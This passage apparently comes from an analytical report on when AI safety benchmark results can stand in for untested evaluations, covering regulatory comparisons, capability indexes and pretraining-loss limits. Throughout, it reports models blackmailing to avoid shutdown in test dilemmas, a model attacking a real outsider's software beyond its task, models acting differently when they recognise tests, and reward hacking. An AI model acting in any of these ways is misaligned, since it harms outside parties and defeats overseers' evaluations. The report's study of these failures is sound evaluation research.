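A single factor explains much less of the variation in safety results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated 134 models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks. One factor accounted for only 47% of the variation, and three accounted for 77%. They interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of context-dependent harm. Strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a correlation of 0.65 with handling of context-dependent harm.

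The reply is a convincing defence of the tests, but it weakens the case for transferring results between them. If truthfulness and refusal are separate properties, accurate tests of them will give independent results, and improving the tests won't make a pass on one evidence about the other. Results could still transfer between tests of the same property. The models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, as high as the correlations between many capability benchmarks.

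Using this requires knowing which tests belong together, and the tests' descriptions aren't a reliable guide. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that AdvBench grouped with a test of borderline health questions, while Do-Not-Answer grouped with TruthfulQA.

The three groups also differ in how their benchmarks are scored. Language models judge all four benchmarks in the refusal group. Both benchmarks in the contextual group look for fixed strings in the answer, and the two in the truthfulness group use a classifier and an automatic measure of text similarity. The factors may therefore partly reflect the scoring, which would be consistent with the results on format. Eight benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of scoring from the effect of what the benchmarks test. Scoring the same answers with each kind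 of scorer, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did, would separate the two.

Even the correlation of 0.89 at least partly reflects a general reluctance to answer. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusal, and a model that declined every request would get a perfect score on each. Both also correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, at between −0.67 and −0.77. A general reluctance to answer is enough to predict one refusal rate from another, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

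## Why can a sound correlation fail for a particular model?

Every correlation so far describes models already tested. It depends on how developers trained those models, whether the models recognised the tests, and how widely their scores were spread. If any of these changes, the next model may not fit the old pattern, even if the original measurement was accurate. An analyst can use past scores to estimate the ordinary scatter that put model C ten points below the line, but not the effect of a training method introduced later.

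### Training aimed at the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They also ran an automated audit of many other situations.

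They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation in scenarios built like the tests, and the effect was surprisingly small. They then instructed the model to consider its ethics when writing its responses, and deleted those instructions before training. These transcripts showed good reasoning as well as good behaviour, and training on them worked much better.

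Another set of transcripts was quite unlike the tests. In these, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the model takes no action itself. The sizes below are in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
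| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour and reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two models can't be told apart by their 1% result on these tests, but they differed in the audit. Training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result.

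The same thing happened in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Among earlier models, a low blackmail rate may well have correlated with good behaviour elsewhere, because no developer had trained for that test. That correlation still holds for those models, but not for a model trained on scenarios like those in the test.

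Broader training did reduce blackmail, even though it wasn't aimed at the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training was conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents. But the advice data, which were also just conversations, improved behaviour in tests where the model uses tools. Good behaviour in chat can therefore carry over to agents, but whether it does depends on the training, and model F's 96% doesn't show how F was trained.

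Capability tests have the same problem. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025) analyses a contest in which entrants adapted language models and the organisers scored them on open and hidden tasks. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.08 in one track and 0.18 in the other. Either the entrants had tuned their models too closely to the open tasks, or the hidden tasks required different skills. Either way, a good score on the open tasks was almost no evidence of a good score on the hidden ones.

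A developer also can't train against failures that nobody has found yet. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes four more kinds of misbehaviour by frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A model's record on the blackmail test wouldn't be enough to tell whether it would do any of these.

### Training aimed at one ability

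A developer can also change a single ability on purpose. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which means the share of tasks it failed doubled.

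This would barely change a general index. If the hacking test were one of 41 benchmarks in a plain average, a drop of 9.5 points would lower the average by about 0.2 points, far less than the two-point differences that are too small to rely on. Most indexes wouldn't include the test, so the drop might not affect their scores at all.

If Y is a hacking test, where a low score is a pass, an index of general ability would make K3.1 Pro look more dangerous than it is, which is a cautious error. The error would not be cautious if Y tested a useful skill that depends on the same material, such as finding security holes to fix them, because the index would then overstate how well the model does useful work. A hospital that picked the model for this work because of its general ability might get worse results than it expected.

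More worryingly, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher on the hacking test than the previous version, Kimi K3, which scored only 33%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which used much more reinforcement learning (training by reward). Because the models are so similar and hacking material was removed from the new model's training, it would have been natural to assume that the new model was at least as safe as K3. The removal did lower its score from what it would otherwise have been, but the rest of the training raised it by far more.

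### Unequal preparation

Models can differ in how well their training prepared them for a particular test, even if no developer tried to raise its model's score on it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer might include many multiple-choice exercises because multiple-choice benchmarks are common. This isn't cheating, since the model never sees the actual questions, but the resulting scores reflect preparation as well as ability.

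Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) measured how much this matters in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by preparing every model equally. For each of 24 benchmarks that come with their own training questions, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each of 61 open models, 1,464 copies in all. They then tested the copies on questions held back from training.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks' rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of models that the benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they agreed on about 76% of pairs. With it, the average was 0.76, which means they agreed on 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

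For normally distributed scores, a simple formula converts tau into an ordinary correlation:

$$\rho = \sin\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right)$$

The average tau then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73 before equal preparation and 0.93 after it. Two links of 0.73 guarantee a correlation between X and Y of at least 0.06, while two links of 0.93 guarantee at least 0.73. Unequal preparation can therefore account for most of the difference between an almost worthless transfer and a fairly strong one. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and this spread raises the correlations both before and after equal preparation.

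A lack of preparation can make a model's benchmark rank misleading. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, Qwen1.5-14B at first ranked about 50th of the 61 models, below a version of GPT-2 with a twentieth of its parameters. After equal preparation it ranked about 14th, so its first rank was a poor guide to what it could learn to do.

Equal preparation also raised the share of variation in scores explained by a single general factor from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among the Qwen models alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the extra dimensions other researchers have interpreted as separate skills may be differences in exposure to the tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) similarly brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks into agreement, using reinforcement learning that needs no training questions.

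Zhang and colleagues directly tested perplexity as a reference measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. They measured it before any fine-tuning and compared it with the benchmark rankings afterwards. It worked well for base models, which have learned only to continue text, with an average tau of 0.78. It worked much less well for models that had also learned to follow instructions, the kind people actually use, where the average tau was 0.51.

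These findings don't justify a transfer in practice. Equal preparation shows a model's potential, but a regulator needs to know how the model performs as released. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. In safety tests, equal preparation would often erase the differences the test is meant to find, because every model would be taught to refuse the test's requests.

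### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model tried to attack software maintained by someone unconnected to the test. It took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

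Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation without internet access. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

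The edits changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but not whether it attacked. With about four edits, it was more likely than not to answer that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. All seven consistently answered the question about harm correctly. If that question were evaluation X, every model would have passed, so a pass would not have helped identify the one that behaved well. The result depends somewhat on the wording, since a simpler question about whether the maintainer was real showed a clear gap for only three models.

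Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's safety training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they don't know enough about its training to confirm this. They also found that the model often gave bad reasons for believing its target was part of the simulation, but never gave equally bad reasons for believing the target was real. Such reasoning can make a harmful action look acceptable, which is a problem for any evaluation that grades a model's reasoning.

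A second experiment ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles. A model that passes because the attack is too difficult may fail an easier version of the test, or fail the same test once it becomes more capable. GPT-5.5's zero would have been poor evidence that its more capable successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would pass. All of these results come from cybersecurity tasks, so the gap between words and actions may be smaller in other kinds of work.

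### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 reflects better behaviour. They found that models generally don't attack when they suspect that they are in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they keep to their intended goals and limits. Newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect this than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs.

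Anthropic is somewhat more optimistic and suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations could be partly right, and we can't tell them apart from the scores alone.

The correlation between two tests weakens when models recognise one more easily than the other. Suppose a model behaves well 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of the chat prompts and 20% of the agent tasks, it scores about 95.1% in chat and 67.8% as an agent. In the running case, it would narrowly pass the chat test, where the mark is 95%, and clearly fail the agent test, where the mark is 75%. An older model that recognised neither test would score 60% on both, so tests that agreed closely for older models can disagree for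 newer ones.

If both tests are easy to recognise, the correlation between them rises instead, because models that are good at spotting tests will do well on both. Results will then appear to transfer well, and they may transfer to other tests that a model can spot, but not necessarily to ordinary use. If recognition also improves with general ability, a capability index will correlate with good safety scores for a reason that has little to do with safety.

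A different kind of suspicion can make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid in the real world. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore overstate the danger, and Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of the replay for this reason. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models express the same belief in real use.

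### Scores near the ceiling

A test can lose its value as evidence because models get better at it. NIST compared seven models on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. All seven scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, but their Cybench scores ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%. The model with the best MMLU-Pro score got 46.9% on Cybench, while a model 0.4 points behind it on MMLU-Pro got 73.5%. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.27.

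If the reference benchmark Z is saturated, models with very different abilities on Y get almost the same score on Z. If X is saturated, much of the difference between models' scores is noise. Suppose X is a chat test with 500 prompts. For a model that refuses 96% of them, the choice of prompts alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the true refusal rates of current models have a standard deviation of one point, the test's reliability is about 0.57, and even a perfect reference couldn't correlate with it above about 0.75. For older models whose true rates had a standard deviation of ten points, the test's reliability would have been close to 1.

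A pass mark near the ceiling makes this worse. F passed by one point, which is only about one standard deviation, so it could easily have failed on another set of prompts.

### Models with no close peers

The fitted line in the running case comes from models with index values between 130 and 150, a range that includes F. At 166, the value Lee gave GPT-6 Astra, the line predicts an impossible agent score of 122%. An S-shaped curve would keep the prediction below 100%, but it would still be a guess because the sample has no models above 150.

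The uncertainty grows with distance from the middle of the sample. With n models, an average index value of $\bar z$ and a typical residual of s, the standard error of a prediction for a new model at z is

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{\sum (z_i-\bar z)^2}}$$

For the five invented models, s is about 7.1 points. At F's index value, the standard error is 7.9 points, and because the sample is small, the 95% range is about 25 points either side of the predicted 78. At an index value of 160, the range is 38 points either side. The formula also assumes that the new model follows the same line as the others, which is uncertain for an unusual model.

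A model can be unusual even if its index value is ordinary. Kimi K3 was well behind leading US models at exploiting security holes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this with a US official's allegation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the allegation is true, K3 could have come close to Fable on the tasks those outputs covered and fallen behind on others. A correlation measured on models trained in the usual way wouldn't predict that gap.

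A correlation can also fail for the specialised medical and financial models whose safety ranks shifted so much between benchmarks, or for a familiar model inside an unfamiliar scaffold. BenchPress's trust probability accounts for whether the table contains similar models, but a correlation alone doesn't show when such models are missing.

### Signs to look for

Several of these mechanisms can affect one model at once. In the table, "X to Y directly" means the relation between the two evaluations among models with the same score on the reference benchmark.

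| Mechanism | Sign to look for | Link it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Training aimed at the test | Training data resemble X, and X improved much more than separate audits | X to Z, and X to Y directly |
| Training aimed at one ability | The developer removed or added material on one subject, or one kind of score moved while the index stayed put | Z to Y |
| Unequal preparation | A little practice on the task changes the order of the models | X to Z and Z to Y |
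| Words that differ from actions | The model condemns an action when asked and takes it during a task | X to Y directly |
| A pass through lack of ability | The model's reasoning cites obstacles instead of harm, or its harmful attempts fail | X to Y directly, if Y is easier |
| Test recognition | The model mentions being in a test more often on X than on Y | X to Y directly |
| Scores near the ceiling | Most recent models are within a few points of each other | Every link to the saturated test |
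| No close peers | The index value is outside the sample, or the training method is new | X to Z and Z to Y |

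## Where do developers and regulators already rely on this inference?

Under EU rules, a company can skip some outside testing of a model that scores no higher than one already assessed. Anthropic may skip expensive trials for models that don't advance the frontier, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed development limits that would depend partly on a measurement taken early in training. In each case, a reference measure Z is used in place of a test that nobody has run on the model. These inferences are simpler than the one about model F because they usually rely only on the link from Z to Y, without a pass on a source evaluation X.

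### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. In September 2026, the Commission's page for the Code still listed its three original chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. They must assess four risks in particular: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

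A company can reduce its duties by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. For anyone else's, the company can rely on the same assumption if it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
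3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
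3. There are no known differences in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it higher.

The company must leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report. In return, some duties fall away:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
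| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Required, unless the company can't find qualified ones | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| Updated report every six months | Required for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required, if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Published summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
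| The company's own evaluations | Required | Required |

Here Z is the set of light-weight benchmarks and Y is the outside evaluation. The main assumption is that a model that scores lower on Z poses no more risk if nothing else relevant has changed. The company must still run its own evaluations, so the credit replaces only a second opinion.

The Code's comparison is stricter than one based on a capability index, because every relevant score counts. In Lee's comparison, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly below GPT-6 Astra on the overall index but above it on software engineering. A company with full access to both models couldn't use Astra as the reference for Fable if the software engineering benchmarks were relevant to the risk.

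Noise in the scores makes the rule even stricter. Suppose the new model and the reference model are equally capable, and their scores on ten benchmarks have independent errors. If the company makes no allowance for error, the new model will score no higher than the reference on all ten in only about 1 in 1,000 comparisons. The rule therefore mostly suits models clearly weaker than the reference, which is sensible.

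The third condition also covers differences that benchmarks don't show. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so they could get identical scores on a test of biological knowledge if the safeguards didn't interfere. But Mythos shouldn't inherit Fable's status for biological risk, because its safeguards are weaker.

### How the comparison can go wrong

A saturated benchmark makes the second condition too easy to meet. If the reference model scores 100%, no later model can score higher, however dangerous it is. The same problem can occur well below 100%. In NIST's comparison, the model that was best at hacking scored slightly lower on MMLU-Pro than one that was much worse at it. Anyone who used MMLU-Pro alone would have judged the first model no more capable than the second.

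The Code requires benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art". This should rule out the worst choices, but good benchmarks may be getting scarce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that leading developers justify releasing models partly by citing upper bounds on the risk. A benchmark can't provide an upper bound once the best models have reached its ceiling.

"Lower than or equal" makes sense for a hacking test, where a low score is reassuring, but taken literally, it would favour the model that refuses less on a test of refusals. A company that includes refusal tests has to reverse those scores before comparing models, although the Code doesn't state this explicitly.

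Another weakness is the word "known" in the third condition. A company that has looked hard for differences in behaviour and found none is in a much better position than one that hasn't looked, but neither knows of a difference. The required internal evaluations help because they should cover tendencies as well as abilities.

The reference model may itself be poorly tested. Under the Code, a model released before July 2025 can qualify as a reference model without a full assessment, as long as nobody has other reasonable grounds to doubt it.

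It is also unclear whether a model that qualified by comparison can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a company could make five comparisons in a row, each with an increase too small to matter, and end up with a model materially more capable than the first. Comparing each new model with the original reference would prevent this.

If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or to complete the duties it skipped. That is a long time at the current pace of releases, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 in September. However, a serious incident involving the reference model can force the company to update the new model's report sooner, because under the Code, incidents with similar models are possible grounds for an update.

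### Measures that decide when testing is due

The Code also bases its security requirements on a model's capabilities. A model is exempt from the requirements to protect against theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. This holds if the downloadable model is better at everything dangerous. But a model that is weaker overall and better at hacking would still be worth stealing, and the Code doesn't specify how to compare two models with different strengths.

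Companies make similar decisions in their own safety policies. These policies set out how and when a developer will test for dangerous abilities and how the results affect release, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, for example, sometimes skips uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. Here general ability is Z and the trial is Y, and the assumption is that a model no stronger than an earlier one gives people no more help.

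Under that assumption, if the stronger model passed by giving no dangerous help, the weaker one would probably pass too. If the stronger model did give dangerous help, the weaker one might or might not, so the company can either test it or apply the same safeguards to both. The second option is more cautious and doesn't require inferring the weaker model's result.

A capability index makes it easier to decide which models are no stronger than another. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in the safety-policy evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. The method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, so a model can get a score without taking any test of dangerous capabilities.

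Some laws use training compute as the reference measure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures. The assumption is that models trained with less compute are less capable and so need less scrutiny.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in many countries relied on an assumption of this kind while companies were turning to other ways of improving their models. The warning now looks right, because Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. As 机器之心 notes, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. A lower threshold would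 cover more models, but it would have to be lowered again if training kept getting more efficient.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and then apply reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on text it hasn't seen, measured at the end of pretraining, so lower is again better.

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring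 a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki's forecast is a more ambitious use of a reference measure than the others. He expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". Y therefore includes tests that don't exist yet, and nobody can measure a correlation with those. His argument relies on the fact that, in the past, surprising new abilities mostly appeared as prediction improved.

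The limit could matter soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the pretraining losses OpenAI measured on its own code for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

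Loss is useful as a reference because it summarises broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

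**It misses what happens after pretraining.** Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their values on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

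The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only models from the same company can be compared. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 index points higher. If five points still equal one doubling of METR's time horizon, o3 can complete tasks roughly twenty times as long as GPT-4o can. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

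Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most. But to treat a model as safe because its loss is still above a safety limit, we would need to know that it can't be much more capable than its loss suggests.

Loss can still be a good predictor in general, despite these examples. 机器之心 gives loss and index scores for ten Claude models: the three in the table, four released in 2026 and three unreleased. The correlation between loss and the index is about −0.98 across all ten and −0.95 among the seven from 2026. Yet the three Sonnet models have the same loss and differ by more than ten points on the index. An analyst who saw only the correlation would be badly misled whenever a developer improved the later stages of training without improving pretraining.

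**Companies could easily make a model's loss look worse.** A developer near the limit could change how training ends, add a second objective, or test on text formatted differently from the training text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't choose models by their loss. Lowering a model's value on a capability index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results.

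Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 140. If the first has a loss of 1.0 per token, the second has a loss of 0.71 and looks much closer to a fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but not differences in the test data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises similar objections but still considers loss useful, especially for following one company's models over time.

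It could encourage riskier training, because companies that can't improve pretraining may put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of separate reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them rewards a model can teach it to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. According to 机器之心, Kaplan links some recently reported incidents to such faulty tasks.

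Pachocki's concern about monitoring is a reasonable counterpoint. Kaplan concedes that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, but he expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems better than a limit on loss alone, partly because the evasion tests and the research measures track something other than general ability.

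### Weaker models can still behave worse

There is a strong case for letting weaker models skip a test that measures ability. If a model couldn't help a novice make a weapon, a clearly weaker model with the same training and tools probably couldn't either. Testing everything is also slow. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and a company with four new models and four risks to assess would have 16 combinations to cover. The Code states the principle that companies "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". Giving every small model the same scrutiny as the largest would also waste a lot of outside expertise.

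Even for ability, the inference holds only if the weaker model is also weaker at the relevant task. A small model with extra training in virology could be worse than a large one at almost everything else and still be more dangerous to release. Better tools can have a similar effect.

The argument doesn't apply to behaviour, since safety scores often don't follow capability. In the running case, the most capable model does best on the agent test, which is the opposite of what the exemption assumes. Model D has an index value of 145 and passes with 85, while Models A, B and C are all weaker and fail. A rule that excused every model weaker than D from testing would have missed all three failures.

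Kaplan's reply contains real figures with the same pattern. Anthropic ran an automated audit of four models that entered the later stages of training together, and gave each a score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

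The smallest model behaved worst and the largest behaved best. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. Four models from one company can't establish a general rule, but they show that a developer can't assume a smaller model, even one made at about the same time, will behave at least as well as a larger one that passed.

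The risk of loss of control depends on both ability and behaviour. Suppose a large model attempts a harmful action in 1% of tasks and succeeds in half of those attempts, while a small model attempts one in 4% of tasks and succeeds in a fifth of them. The small model causes harm in 0.8% of tasks and the large one in 0.5%. A developer could reasonably skip the weapons test for the small model if the large model passed it, but would still need to run the agent test.

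## How can a proposed transfer be checked before anyone relies on it?

Researchers in medicine and school testing have long compared two things through a third. They have also made many of the direct comparisons, so they know roughly how often the indirect ones mislead. Their findings suggest a way to check whether model F should get credit for the agent test.

### Drugs compared through a placebo

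Suppose one set of trials compares drug A with a placebo, another compares drug B with the same placebo, and nobody has compared A with B. Simply comparing the patients who took A with those who took B loses the benefit of randomisation, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

Bucher and colleagues proposed the standard alternative in 1997, in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis*. It compares each drug's advantage over the placebo:

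$$d_{AB} = d_{AC} - d_{BC}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(d_{AB}) = \mathrm{Var}(d_{AC}) + \mathrm{Var}(d_{BC})$$

Each d is the effect of one treatment relative to another, usually the logarithm of an odds ratio. If A halves the odds of a stroke relative to the placebo (an odds ratio of 0.5) and B lowers them by a fifth (0.8), the odds ratio for A relative to B is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. This estimate is less certain than either of the two used to calculate it, because their variances add. If each logarithm has a standard error of 0.15, the 95% interval is 0.37 to 0.67 for A relative to the placebo and 0.41 to 0.95 for A relative to B.

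For the same number of patients, a direct comparison is four times as precise as an indirect one. An indirect comparison splits the patients between two sets of trials, which doubles the variance of each estimate, and adding the two estimates' variances doubles it again.

The subtraction also assumes that the relative effects are constant across the trials' populations, as *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons* states. The patients in one set of trials can be sicker than those in the other, as long as being sicker doesn't change how much a drug helps. If A works best in young people and its trials enrolled mostly young people, the comparison will be biased in A's favor. The common treatment must also be the same in both sets. As *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis* points out, testing whether the indirect result is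 right requires further information, such as a trial of A against B.

Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011), in *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*, found 112 networks of three sets of trials that allowed both kinds of comparison, covering 1,552 trials and 478,775 patients in total. The direct and indirect results differed significantly in 16 networks (14%), compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. Disagreement was more common when there were few trials and when outcomes were judged subjectively. Safety tests may be prone to the same problem, because many depend on a grader's judgment of what counts as harmful.

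In 39 of the networks, the direct comparison showed a significant difference between the two treatments. The indirect comparison gave the same result in only 13 of these, and in one it significantly favoured the other treatment. Most of the remaining mismatches probably reflect the indirect method's lower precision rather than a real contradiction, but someone with only the indirect results would still have missed most of the differences.

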